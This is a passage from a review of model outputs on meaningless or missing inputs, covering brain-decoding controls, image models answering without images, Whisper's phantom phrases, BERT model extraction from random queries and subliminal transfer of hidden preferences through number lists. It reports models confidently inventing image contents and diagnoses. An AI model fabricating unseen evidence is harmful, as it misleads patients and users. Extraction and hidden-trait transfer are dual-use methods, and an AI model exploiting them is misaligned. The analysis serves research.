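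The difference shows that the text depended on the recording, but the task was easier than it looks. The main dataset had only 661 different sentences in about 29,000 recordings, an average of 44 recordings per sentence. Yang and colleagues split the recordings at random between training and testing, so almost every test sentence probably also occurred in training. Identifying one of 661 sentences takes at most log₂ 661, or 9.4 bits, of information from the recording, and the model could produce the wording from memory. A stricter control would use MEG recorded during a different sentence, because Gaussian noise differs from MEG in many ways and a network could react to those differences without having learned anything about speech.

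Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, repeated the noise test on ZuCo with eight models, and again EEG did no better than noise. They blame the dataset, because a person's EEG changes between days and even within a session, and ZuCo has no repeated readings that would help a model separate the effect of the sentence from these changes. They therefore collected a new dataset, COFETT, over eight days. Volunteers read each sentence word by word and then recalled it silently, repeating some sentences four times and others 16 times.

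They also switched the models from generating text to predicting a sentence's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The score is the correlation between the predicted and correct embeddings. On COFETT, the correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.17 for EEG inputs and from 0.01 to 0.07 for noise.

The noise scores for all eight models are identical to those on ZuCo, to the last digit given, which undermines what would otherwise be good evidence of linguistic information in EEG. Different sentences from different people should have produced at least small differences, so it is doubtful that these figures come from a separate noise test on COFETT. The training and test recordings came from different sessions, but volunteers repeated sentences, so the test sentences may also have appeared in training. A correlation of 0.17 also falls far short of decoding a readable sentence. After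 allowing for the person and the time between recordings, Zhang and colleagues found that two recordings of the same sentence were only slightly more alike than recordings of different sentences.

### Pictures from brain scans

Failure is harder to see in a reconstructed picture, because the picture can have the right subject and still be wrong in every detail. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) examined two methods that had produced strikingly realistic pictures from functional MRI (fMRI), Takagi and Nishimoto's method and Ozcelik and VanRullen's Brain-Diffuser. Both predict several sets of features from the scan, including CLIP features that represent a caption of the picture the person saw, and give them to a diffusion model.

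The original results used the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), for which each volunteer viewed thousands of photographs. Shirakawa and colleagues first confirmed that the methods worked on NSD. Brain-Diffuser recovered most of the layout and subject matter, and the other method recovered the subject matter. They then tried Deeprecon, a dataset designed so that its training and test pictures shared no categories. It had no captions, so the team recruited people online to write five for each training picture.

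On Deeprecon, both methods still produced realistic pictures, but these resembled the originals much less. Even when the original was a simple geometric shape, they produced a realistic image. An older and simpler method called iCNN, which adjusts a picture until its features match those predicted from the scan, gave recognisable results on both datasets.

In a second experiment, the researchers shuffled the fMRI values across all the test pictures, separately for each voxel (a small volume of brain), so the scans no longer corresponded to particular pictures. They then followed Takagi and Nishimoto's selection procedure, generating five pictures and keeping the one most similar to the target. Some of the selected pictures looked convincing even when all the features came from shuffled scans. Because the selection used the target picture, information about the target reached the result without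 passing through the brain data. Brain-Diffuser's creators had not selected pictures this way.

Choosing among five pictures can add at most log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, but this could be enough to imitate a successful reconstruction because the NSD photographs are less varied than their number suggests. A map of their caption features showed about 40 clusters, each describable by a word such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis", and the test pictures fell into the same clusters as the training pictures. If pictures made from shuffled scans fell at random among 40 equally common subjects, the chance that at least one of five had the right subject would be 1 − (39/40)⁵, or about 12%. Over 500 test pictures, this would give about 60 matches, more than enough to fill a figure.

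### Output dimension collapse

Shirakawa and colleagues trace the limited variety partly to the decoder. Both methods predict features by ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the weights small. Let the rows of *X* be the training scans and the rows of *Y* the features of the corresponding pictures. For a new scan **x**, the prediction is

**ŷ** = *Y*ᵀ*X*(*X*ᵀ*X* + *λI*)⁻¹**x** = Σ_*i* *m_i* **y**_*i*,

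where *λ* controls how strongly the method penalises large weights, *I* is the identity matrix, **y**_*i* is the feature vector of the *i*-th training picture, and the multipliers *m_i* depend on the scan. Whatever the scan contains, the prediction is a weighted sum of feature vectors from the training pictures.

For example, if the only training pictures show giraffes, with features (1, 0, 0), and tennis, with features (0, 1, 0), the third entry of every prediction will be zero. The decoder therefore can't predict a boat with features (0, 0, 1), even from a perfect recording of somebody looking at one. Shirakawa and colleagues call this restriction output dimension collapse.

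With thousands of varied training pictures, the sum could in principle reach almost any set of features, but it often doesn't. *Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct mental images, attributes this to ridge regression, which favours the directions in which the training features vary most. If the features form a few clusters, those directions mainly separate one cluster from another, so predictions tend to fall near the clusters.

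Shirakawa and colleagues removed one cluster of NSD images, such as skiing, from the training data, then decoded scans of people looking at pictures from that cluster. The predictions often fell in other clusters. Accuracy at identifying the correct cluster was frequently 0%, while guessing would give 2.5%. In simulations, the problem disappeared when the training data included enough clusters, even if the total number of examples stayed the same. The number of clusters needed grew in proportion to the number of feature dimensions. A decoder can therefore learn to predict new combinations without seeing examples of them all.

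The same decoder often scored above chance in the most common test in this field, pairwise identification. In this test, a program compares the prediction with the correct picture and one other, and counts a success if the prediction is closer to the correct one. Suppose a test set has *k* equally common subjects. The decoder distinguishes different subjects with probability *q* but can only guess between two pictures of the same subject. Its expected accuracy is

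0.5/*k* + *q*(1 − 1/*k*).

If *q* = 1, the score is 75% with two subjects and nearly 99% with 40. A decoder that recovered only the subject, such as "giraffe" or "tennis", could therefore get an almost perfect score.

The generator adds a further limit. When Shirakawa and colleagues gave the two text-guided methods features calculated from the target pictures instead of brain data, both returned pictures with subjects similar to the targets' but different visual details. Better scans or decoders could not fix this, because the features didn't preserve enough of the original pictures.

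### Reconstruction that survives harder tests

These findings don't show that all pictures reconstructed from brain scans are spurious. Shirakawa and colleagues also compared each prediction with the correct picture and all 8,859 training pictures for one volunteer, and counted a success only if the correct picture was the closest match. Guessing would succeed about once in 8,860 tries. Brain-Diffuser's CLIP features almost never succeeded, but the features used by iCNN, which come from the middle layers of an image-recognition network, did moderately well. Many of the training pictures must have shown the same subject as the test picture, so recognising the subject would not have been enough to pick out the correct one.

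An earlier experiment by Miyawaki and colleagues is perhaps the clearest success. Volunteers viewed grids of 10 × 10 squares, each either patterned or blank. The researchers trained separate decoders for small areas of the grid on only 400 random patterns, then combined the decoders' predictions. They reconstructed crosses and letters that had not appeared in training. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible grids, so choosing from a few memorised patterns can't explain the results. The method also has no large generator that could supply a plausible letter.

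Kamitani's laboratory carried out the critical study, developed iCNN and took part in the work on grids, so an independent comparison would be useful. The test with 8,860 candidates evaluated the predicted features, not the finished pictures. Both results are still much stronger evidence than realistic examples, because a generator can't pass these tests just by producing realistic pictures.

A method may use the brain scan but need very little of the information in it. In *BrainBits* (2024), Mayo and colleagues passed the brain data through a narrow bottleneck before reconstruction and measured how quality changed with the bottleneck's width. Surprisingly little information was enough to produce results close to those of the full method. A high score can therefore come from a weak signal and a strong generator, and switching to a better generator may look like progress in reading the brain.

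### Pictures that people only imagine

Brain activity provides weaker evidence about a picture someone imagines than about one they see, because it is fainter and less detailed during imagination. There are also too few recordings of imagination to train a decoder on them alone, so researchers usually train on scans of people looking at pictures, then apply the decoder when the same people imagine one.

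The review collects published results for such decoders. In each trial, a human judge saw the target and two reconstructions and picked the one that matched the target, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The wrong option came from the same program given a different brain pattern, so a realistic style gave neither picture an advantage.

| Decoder | Seen pictures | Imagined pictures | Drop in percentage points |
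|---|---|---|---|
| MindEye2 | 83.1% | 57.0% | 26.1 |
| MindEye1 | 84.3% | 73.0% | 11.3 |
| iCNN | 74.5% | 66.2% | 8.4 |
| Brain-Diffuser | 80.1% | 74.0% | 6.2 |
| MIRAGE | 84.2% | 78.3% | 5.9 |

MindEye2 scored close to the best decoders on seen pictures but came last on imagined ones. For simple imagined shapes it scored 50.2%, so the judges could learn essentially nothing from its pictures about which shape the volunteer had in mind. The results come from two separate reports, which limits how precisely the decoders can be compared. A sixth method, by Takagi and Nishimoto, didn't differ significantly from chance even on seen pictures.

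The better scores are evidence of real information, since the comparison cancels the effect of the generator's realism. But only 12 of the imagined pictures in the dataset, six simple shapes and six complex scenes, had an image to compare against. Telling 12 pictures apart takes at most 3.6 bits. The volunteers had memorised all 12 before the session. Zhang, Liang and Zhou found no study that had reconstructed a newly invented mental image and scored it against a picture.

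Nobody can observe a mental image, so researchers score a reconstruction against the picture that the volunteer memorised, which can reward the generative prior. Suppose someone memorises a photograph of a beach but forgets the boat in it. A generator that adds boats to most beaches would score higher than a faithful reconstruction, which would leave the boat out. The reviewers also suggest rerunning a decoder on the recording from another trial with the same kind of picture. If the score stays the same, the decoder recovered only the kind of picture.

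### Questions about images that nobody supplied

A chatbot's evidence can be missing, for instance because an upload failed. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images and sent them to leading models of 2025 without the images. The study is unrelated to the brain decoder MIRAGE. The questions covered 20 categories, from chest X-rays to number plates. Another model, GPT-5, checked whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. Every model tested answered confidently more than 60% of the time on average. Recognising that an image is missing is a form of abstention, which depends on training.

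The models invented very specific details, none of which could be information about an image, because they had been given no image. Asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas number plate and counted 98 people in a crowd. It identified a newspaper as Spanish at its full reasoning setting and as Chinese at a lower one, quoting headlines or phrases each time.

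An instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate of invention to between 90% and 100% for most models. The models detected the missing image more often on the companies' chat websites than when a program called them directly. However, adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the question raised the rate of invention on the websites to similar levels. The models seem to have relied on the wording of the request to judge whether an image was present.

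The team also asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, again with a note falsely saying that the image was attached. Normal results and refusals were among the most common replies, but diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, were more common in total. These replies reflect what the model associates with a request for a diagnosis, but a patient whose photograph failed to upload could mistake "melanoma" for a finding about their own skin.

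### Information in the question and information in the image

A reply without an image can still be correct. On six widely used benchmarks of visual understanding, Asadi and colleagues found that four models kept on average 70–80% of their normal accuracy when they received the questions but not the images. To see how this is possible, write *A* for the correct answer, *Q* for the question and *V* for the image. The total information about the answer is

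*I*(*A*;*Q*,*V*) = *I*(*A*;*Q*) + *I*(*A*;*V*|*Q*).

The first term on the right is the information in the question alone, including its list of options, and the second is the information the image adds. A medical question may describe a patient's age and symptoms so fully that one diagnosis is likely even without the image. Accuracy with the image present reflects both terms, so a high score doesn't show that the model used the image.

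The 70–80% figure overstates the problem somewhat, because it includes lucky guesses. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions, GPT-5.1 answered 48% correctly without images and 76% with them, so it kept 63% of its accuracy. But guessing among four options would give 25%. Subtracting that from both scores leaves 23 points without images and 51 with them, so GPT-5.1 kept 45% of its accuracy above chance. The overstatement is greater for yes-or-no questions, on which guessing gives 50%.

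The paper's counts also imply that Gemini 3 Pro kept only about half of its accuracy on three of the benchmarks without the images. On two of these, the gain from adding the images was larger than the score without them, although the paper states that this never happened.

One test used a version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, a small language model that cannot process images. The team trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a benchmark about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading image models and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. Since it never saw an X-ray, it must have learned from clues in the wording and the options which answers the benchmark tends to treat as correct. The radiologists had not practised on 100,000 of the benchmark's questions, so the comparison is very weak evidence about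 medical skill.

Asadi and colleagues also removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without its image, which left about a quarter of the questions on each of three benchmarks. On the remaining questions in MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions with five options, the models scored between 15% and 23% with the images, about the same as guessing. On the remaining MMMU-Pro questions they still scored between 67% and 73%, so they do use images for some tasks. This filter also removes many easy questions, so scores may have fallen partly because the remaining questions are harder.

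### Why telling a model to guess lowered its score

Benchmark designers often look for questions that don't need an image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. When Asadi and colleagues did this with GPT-5.1, it scored lower on all three benchmarks they tried than when they left out the images without telling it. On MMMU-Pro, accuracy was lower in 23 of 30 subjects and higher in five.

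The question contained the same information in both cases, so the model must have used less of it when told to guess. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the instruction to guess makes the model reason cautiously from the stated facts, whereas a model that behaves as though an image is present also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark and on associations that would normally accompany an image. Naming the benchmark in the prompt improved Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, which fits the idea that models have learned such patterns.

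They didn't examine the model's internal processing, though, and the prompts allow a simpler explanation. The model was told to answer from the image, then told that the image had been removed and asked to guess and give a reason. These conflicting instructions could lower the score by themselves. Whatever the cause, asking a model to guess is a poor way to measure how much a question reveals about its answer, because the result can be too low.

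Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of the problem inside two open models when the image was present. They ran each question with and without its image, then labelled the reply produced with the image. They labelled it a mirage if the two replies gave the same answer in similar words, assuming that the image had made little difference. They labelled it genuine if, in the run without the image, the model had detected that the image was missing.

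They also rephrased each question four times and looked for questions where the wording changed the label, which gave pairs of replies about the same image and nearly the same question. They then used a linear classifier to predict the label from the activations. On radiology questions, it was right for 72–75% of replies in the main set of activations, compared with about 60% for a classifier given only the words. On the two other benchmarks, the classifier using activations was right for 57–68% of replies, sometimes only slightly better than the one using words. The models' activations therefore contain some information about whether a reply depends on the image, but not enough to rely on.

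Another classifier reached up to 97% by using the difference between the activations with and without the image. This result is less impressive than it looks because the activations included those of the replies, and a reply that mentions a missing image differs from a normal answer in any case. The researchers had defined the labels by comparing the same two replies, so the classifier's input already contained much of the information used to assign the labels.

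Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that a model can produce a mirage in two ways. It can answer from patterns in the text and ignore the image, or it can form an internal representation of visual details that aren't there. They suggest that the second process is more common in radiology, where one of the models got little help from the text of the questions. If they are right, rewriting benchmark questions to remove textual clues would not prevent the second kind of mirage. They present the proposal as a hypothesis, and their evidence is that classifiers worked better on some benchmarks than on others, which could have other causes. Testing the hypothesis would require changing the supposed visual representation and observing whether the answer changes.

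### Transcripts of silence

Speech recognisers can also produce text when there is no speech to transcribe. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues found that about 1% of transcripts from OpenAI's Whisper contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. This happened more often with speakers whose recordings contained longer stretches without speech, which are common in people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

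Barański and colleagues (2025) gave Whisper sounds that contained no speech, and it repeatedly produced the same small set of phrases. Deleting these phrases from later transcripts reduced the error rate. The phrases can still carry information about the recording, even though they don't describe the sound. If "thanks for watching" appears in a transcript of a medical appointment, the most likely explanation is that nobody was speaking at that moment.

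The wording also suggests where the model learned it. People thank viewers at the end of online videos, and subtitles sometimes show closing messages or credits while nobody is talking. Whisper was trained on a huge collection of recordings and transcripts from the internet, which probably included many silences paired with text of this kind.

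## What replies to meaningless inputs reveal about the model

Replies to meaningless inputs can reveal much more about a model than a stock phrase such as Whisper's "thanks for watching". If the model is simple enough, a few replies can reveal everything it does.

### Two inputs that determine a function

Suppose a program multiplies any pair of numbers by a 2×2 matrix *A* that its users can't see. A user enters (1, 0) and gets (2, 0), then enters (1, 1) and gets (3, 3). Multiplication by a matrix is linear, so subtracting one input from the other has the same effect as subtracting the outputs:

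*A*(0, 1) = *A*(1, 1) − *A*(1, 0) = (3, 3) − (2, 0) = (1, 3).

The columns of the matrix are therefore (2, 0) and (1, 3), and the program sends any input (*x*, *y*) to (2*x* + *y*, 3*y*). The user can now predict that (5, −2) will give (8, −6).

Any other two pairs would have worked, provided that neither was a multiple of the other. If somebody had fitted the matrix to real measurements, the two replies would also contain whatever information the matrix had retained from them, even though the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) are unrelated to those measurements.

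Two replies are enough only because the user already knows that the function is linear, and neural networks are not linear. For example, a unit might return max(0, *wx*), where *w* is an unknown positive weight. It returns 0 for every negative *x*, so even a million negative inputs would reveal nothing more about *w*, but a single positive input would determine it exactly. A large network's replies also depend on its weights, so they constrain what those weights could be. But replies to inputs from one region of the input space may reveal little about how the network behaves in another, so anyone who studies them has to make assumptions about the inputs they haven't tried.

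Part of the linear example does carry over to language models, according to Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*. They built large tables in which each row belongs to a prompt *h* and each column to a possible continuation. The entries are the log probabilities that the model assigns, after subtracting an average. A table has rank *r* if every row is a weighted sum of the same *r* rows. The tables for modern models came close to having a low rank, so the row *L*(*h*) for a sensible prompt is roughly

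*L*(*h*) ≈ Σ_*i* *c_i* *L*(*h_i*),

even if every *h_i* is nonsense. Suppose two nonsense prompts give three possible next tokens the scores (2, 0, −2) and (0, 3, −3), and the coefficients are 0.5 and 1. The sensible prompt should then give them about (1, 3, −4). The same coefficients apply to later tokens, so Golowich and colleagues could continue a sensible prompt by querying the model only on nonsense. With OLMo-1b, a small open model, the text was coherent. Its token probabilities were closer to the model's own than those of earlier versions saved during the same training run.

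The coefficients depend on the sensible prompt, so any information about that prompt enters through them. The replies to nonsense provide information about how this model continues text. The tables did not have a low rank at the start of training, so the model learned this structure rather than getting it from its architecture alone.

### Learning from answers to random words

In an older experiment, *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) measured how much of a model's skill can be learned from its replies to nonsense. They gave random sequences of words to BERT-based models that each performed a single task, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. They then trained a second model on the answers and tested it on real examples.

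A typical sequence began "cent 1977, preparation", and the original model rated it negative with 77% probability. That rating is neither right nor wrong, since the words don't express an opinion. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies on answers about text from Wikipedia.

| Task | Original model | Copy trained on random words | Copy trained on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a sentence | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
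| Whether one sentence implies another | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| Finding an answer in a passage (F1) | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 76.1% | Training failed | 66.8% |

F1 measures the overlap between two answers, on a scale to 100. Guessing would give about 50% on sentiment and 33% on implication, so the answers to random words contained a lot of information about both tasks. The copy never saw a real review or a human-chosen label, so what it learned about sentiment in these experiments came from the original model's training, through that model's answers to random words.

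The answers didn't contain everything the copy needed. If each of the 67,349 answers for sentiment had been just "positive" or "negative", together they could have held at most 67,349 bits, or about 8 kilobytes, far too little to specify a network with hundreds of millions of weights. The copy started from the public version of BERT, which already contained general knowledge of English. This knowledge supplied the rest, as the assumption of linearity did in the matrix example.

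The inputs weren't completely random. For implication, the researchers made the second sentence by replacing three words of the first, because unrelated random sentences didn't work well enough. Even so, the copy lost more accuracy on implication than on sentiment. One likely reason is that single words reveal much of a review's sentiment, and the model's replies to random strings can show how it weighs each word, whereas implication depends more on how two sentences relate. On yes-or-no questions, the original model was only 14 points better than always giving the more common answer, so the copy may have had little to learn from its replies.

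The researchers also trained five versions of the question-answering model on the same data, changing only the random seed. The versions agreed closely with each other on real questions (average F1 of 90.4) but much less on random words (41.2). A single reply to nonsense therefore reflects the randomness of one training run as much as what the model learned about questions.

The copy trained on random words didn't reproduce those accidents very well. On new random queries, its agreement with the original was 50.5, not much higher than the agreement between separately trained versions. It seems the accidents partly cancelled out over tens of thousands of replies, while the regularities that all versions share accumulated. Consistent with this, Krishna and colleagues found that copies were better when trained on queries where the versions agreed than on queries where they disagreed.

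### Learning digits from outputs that nobody used

In the copying experiment, the replies were related to the task because the model labelled nonsense as positive or negative. Cloud and colleagues (2025) removed this connection. They trained a small "teacher" network to recognise handwritten digits, then used its outputs to train a second "student" network. The student learned to recognise digits after training only on noise images and teacher outputs that had never represented any digit. The researchers called this kind of transfer subliminal learning.

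Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the experiment, which works as follows:

1. A network with random weights has 13 outputs. Ten stand for the digits 0 to 9, and three "ghost" outputs stand for nothing.
2. One copy becomes the teacher. It trains on 50,000 labelled digits, and only the ten digit outputs count towards its score. The ghost outputs still change, because they depend on the same inner layers.
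3. A second copy of the untrained network becomes the student. It receives 60,000 images of random noise and learns to match the teacher's three ghost outputs for each one.
4. The researchers then show the student real digits and read its ten digit outputs, which have received no training at all.

Guessing would be right about 10% of the time. Cloud and colleagues' student exceeded 50% accuracy, and the repetition averaged 55% over 100 random seeds, with single runs between 26% and 76%. The noise contained no information about digits, so everything the student learned about them must have come from the teacher's responses and the starting weights the two models shared.

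### Why the student needs the same starting weights

Suppose the inner layers had only two weights, which started at 0 in both the teacher and the student, and digit training moved the teacher's to (1, 2). If the ghost output for some noise image is the sum of the two weights, the teacher's output is 3 and the student's is 0. Gradient descent raises the student's weights equally until they sum to 3, so the student ends at (1.5, 1.5). Its distance from the teacher has fallen from 2.24 to 0.71.

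A student that started at (−3, 6) would already match the teacher's output of 3, so it would learn nothing and stay 5.66 away from the teacher. A second noise image that weighted the two numbers differently would determine them both, as the second input did for the matrix. The ambiguity is much greater in real networks. The digit classifier has about 270,000 weights, but the ghost probabilities for 60,000 images provide at most 120,000 independent numbers.

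The general argument is similar. Let *d* be the change that digit training made to the teacher's weights, and let *J* be the matrix that describes how the ghost outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If the student starts where the teacher started, their ghost outputs differ by about *Jd*. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by *ηJᵀJd*, where *η* is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

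*dᵀ*(*ηJᵀJd*) = *η*‖*Jd*‖²,

which is never negative. If *d* was itself one small step towards better digit recognition, the student's step must also improve its recognition or leave it unchanged, to a first approximation. With a different starting point, the gap between the two networks includes their initial differences as well as *d*, so the guarantee no longer holds.

In diffusion models the data determine which picture goes with which noise, whereas a ghost output depends on the network's random initial weights because the digit data don't specify its value.

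### How a weak overlap adds up

The guarantee covers a single small step, but real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora measured at each step whether the direction that improved the ghost outputs also improved digit recognition. It did on 78% of steps, though the average cosine between the two directions was only 0.0075. Two unrelated directions in a space of 270,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.002, so the alignment was weak but larger than expected by chance.

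To test whether this alignment caused the learning, they removed the helpful component from every step that had one. Accuracy on digits dropped to 10%, while the student matched the ghost outputs as well as before. This is good evidence that the alignment matters, but the intervention removed only the overlap that helped digit recognition and left the overlap that harmed it, which would lower accuracy by itself. Removing the component from every step, whether it helped or harmed, would have been a cleaner test. In another run, a training method intended to suppress subliminal learning reduced the alignment early on, but accuracy still reached 49%.

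Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, traced the effect further, from the noise image to the student's digit outputs. For one teacher step and one student step, they show that the scores for a digit image change by approximately

Δ*z* ≈ −*ηη_T* *MMᵀ*∇*ℓ*,

where *η_T* is the teacher's step size and −∇*ℓ* is the direction in which the scores should move to favour the right digit. The matrix *M* is a product of three parts: the weights that lead to the digit outputs, those that lead to the ghost outputs, and a "kernel" that measures how far a change prompted by the noise image also affects the digit image. Any matrix of the form *MMᵀ* is positive semidefinite, which means that **v**ᵀ*MMᵀ***v** is at least zero for every vector **v**. The scores therefore never move against the right answer, though they may not move at all.

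They tested this account on a network with one hidden layer.

| Student | Accuracy on real digits |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 75.2% |
| Same start, training only the shared inner layer | 73.1% |
| Same start, training only the ghost-output weights | 8.4% |
| Different starting weights | 9.5% |
| No training | 8.4% |

Nearly all of the learning happened in the layer that the two sets of outputs share. The student's digit outputs work because their weights stay at their starting values, and the teacher's inner layer learned to work with digit weights that started at the same values.

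The kernel account also predicts that more ghost outputs will help, since the rank of *MMᵀ* can't exceed their number. Accuracy rose steeply between one ghost output and about five to ten, then levelled off at roughly 83%. The student also learned more from noise than from real digits. Li, Ying and colleagues attribute this to variety, because noise activates the inner layer in many directions and digits in only some of them. Images with shuffled pixels are as meaningless to a person as noise but worked worse than real digits, so a lack of meaning isn't what makes an input useful.

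The extension to many steps is less certain than the result for one step because it assumes that interference from other training images averages out over time. This assumption fits the measurements but isn't part of the proof.

### Number sequences that transmit a preference

Subliminal learning also occurs in language models. For example, researchers use a system prompt to tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that refers to cats and fine-tune another copy of the same model on the rest. Li, Ying and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B and asked each version for its favourite animal 2,000 times. The original model named the cat in 3.1% of replies, a student trained on numbers from a teacher with no preference in 2.9%, and the student of the cat-loving teacher in 91.1%.

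The lists therefore carried information about the teacher's hidden instruction, although a person reading them would see only numbers. This information is usable, in the first section's sense, by a student that shares the teacher's weights but apparently not by other readers. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models of four other sizes on the 7-billion-parameter teacher's numbers, and none moved more than 0.7 percentage points towards cats. Transfer also failed in both directions between Qwen and OLMo.

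*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes that the teacher behaves much like a random network when it produces such data. A student can recover the cause of a shift in the numbers only if its internal structure produces the same shifts from the same causes. This would also explain why shuffling the numbers within a reply destroys the signal, as Cloud and colleagues found.

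Blank and colleagues offer a more specific mechanism. They averaged the difference between the teacher's activations with the cat prompt and with a neutral one to get a single steering vector, a direction that can be added to a model's activations. A model without the cat prompt still generated numbers that passed on the preference once they added this vector. When they removed the vector from a teacher that had the prompt, the preference almost disappeared from the student.

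Fine-tuning gave the student a similar vector, and undoing the change along that vector removed more than half of the learned behaviour. In tests of 16 animals, the method also predicted failures. When the vector couldn't make the original model prefer an animal, such as the giraffe or the frog, that preference wasn't transmitted through numbers either.

This account doesn't explain the digit classifier. Adding a fixed vector to a layer is equivalent to changing its biases, the constants that the layer adds whatever the input. Blank and colleagues therefore trained only a digit student's biases on the ghost outputs, and accuracy stayed near 10%. This makes sense because recognising digits requires different responses to different images, whereas a preference for cats can be the same change in every conversation. Both cases require a common starting point, but the teacher seems to pass on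 a different kind of change in each.

The effect is also less robust in language models than in the digit student. In three language models, Blank and colleagues found it only when they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights, and not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates, whereas the digit student needed neither LoRA nor a particular optimiser.

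*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the preference also depended on the system prompt. It weakened or vanished when the system prompt at testing differed from the one used in fine-tuning, even if the only change was to remove Qwen's standard self-introduction. A student whose preference depends on that introduction has learned something narrower than a general preference for wolves.

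How strongly a student picks up the teacher's preference also depends on the content of the teacher's prompts. Li, Ying and colleagues trained students on replies to three kinds of prompt, and the cat preference reached 91% with random numbers, 63% with gibberish and 34% with medical questions. They take this as support for the kernel account, in which varied inputs transmit more. A simpler explanation is that a medical question largely determines its answer, so the teacher's preference has fewer chances to affect the choice of words.

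### What models write when given almost nothing

Giving a model almost no input and reading what it writes is a more direct way to study its replies than training a student. Kwon and Zou collected 256,000 texts in this way from 16 language models in four families, with 3 billion to 671 billion parameters. They wrote 36 prompts in six styles, including "Actually," and "This article presents,", and some with only punctuation. They left out the chat template, the markers that normally tell a model where a user's message begins and ends. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled the topic of each text.

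| Family | Mathematics and programming | Religion | Share of programming texts rated advanced or expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 51.7% | Under 0.05% | 68.2% |
| Qwen | 22.7% | 2.6% | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek | 19.9% | 4.6% | 56.4% |
| Llama | Lowest of the four | 1.9% | 27.6% |

Llama wrote mostly about other subjects, led by literature at 9.1% and psychology at 7.6%. Qwen often produced multiple-choice exam questions, which Kwon and Zou suspect reflects its training data.

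GPT-OSS-120B had labelled some of its own output, so two other models also labelled 32,768 of the texts. All three gave the same label for only 63% of them, but the differences between model families remained. A second model's difficulty ratings also showed GPT-OSS writing the most advanced material, though by a smaller margin. Topics differed little between two random halves of the prompts, each of which included every prompt style.

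A single text is a fairly good clue to which model wrote it. A simple classifier identified the right family 80% of the time and the right model 50% of the time. Always guessing the largest family would be right about 44% of the time, and guessing a model at random about 6%. Identifying one of 16 equally common models takes 4 bits of information, and 50% accuracy implies that each text carries at least about 1 bit. The classifier was trained and tested on texts from the same 36 prompts, so it might do worse on texts from other prompts.

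A model's topic preferences are a poor guide to its abilities. GPT-OSS wrote about law in fewer than 0.2% of its texts, but Kwon and Zou note that it doesn't necessarily do worse than the other families on legal benchmarks.

### Defaults of the model and effects of the set-up

The percentages describe a model together with a set of prompts and a way of choosing tokens. If *T* is the topic, *S* the style of the prompt and *M* the model, the information about the topic splits in the same way as the information from a question and its image:

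*I*(*T*;*S*,*M*) = *I*(*T*;*S*) + *I*(*T*;*M*|*S*).

The second term measures how far models differ when they receive the same kind of prompt, so it is the better measure of their defaults. The first term comes from the experimenter's choices, and it isn't zero here. Openings such as "This article presents" led to more medicine and biology, while punctuation and conversational openings led to more mathematics and programming, so a study that used only one style would have reported different most common topics.

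Agreement between models under one prompt may come from the prompt, as with Watkins's recurring definitions, whereas differences between them under that prompt can't.

The chat template has an even larger effect. With it, the models often replied to a vague opening by asking what the user wanted to discuss. In a separate test, 14 models wrote metaphors about time. With the template, most of the metaphors described time as a river or a weaver, but without it they also included mirrors, architects, currency and shadows. Neither result is the model's "real" behaviour, because the template adds text to the prompt, but omitting it makes the input less like the conversations on which chat models are trained.

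Kwon and Zou generated every text at a temperature of 1 with the least likely tokens excluded, so their results can't show which habits would persist under a different decoding rule. This matters most for the 6.8% of texts that fell into a loop, repeating a phrase at least five times in a row. The share was 1.9% for DeepSeek and 10.3% for Qwen, but it also depends on how long the models are allowed to write. DeepSeek's loops began after about 3,000 characters on average and Qwen's after about 6,300, so a shorter limit would probably have cut off more of Qwen's texts before they started looping.

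The repeated phrases can still reveal what a model has learned. Some from Qwen and GPT-OSS were polite endings such as "let me know", which suggests that training on conversations affects these models even outside a conversation. One from DeepSeek was a mathematics question from a "human" and an answer from "gpt". The model may have memorised it from training data or invented it in a familiar format, and the text alone doesn't show which.

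Other loops contained links to personal social media accounts. Many were broken or invented, but one text from a Llama model included Facebook and Instagram addresses that worked in January 2026. An invented address would rarely match a real account, so a working link is much stronger evidence of memorised training text than a link that only looks plausible. A broken link is harder to interpret, because the model may have invented it or the owner may have deleted the account.

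## How to tell an informative output from an arbitrary one

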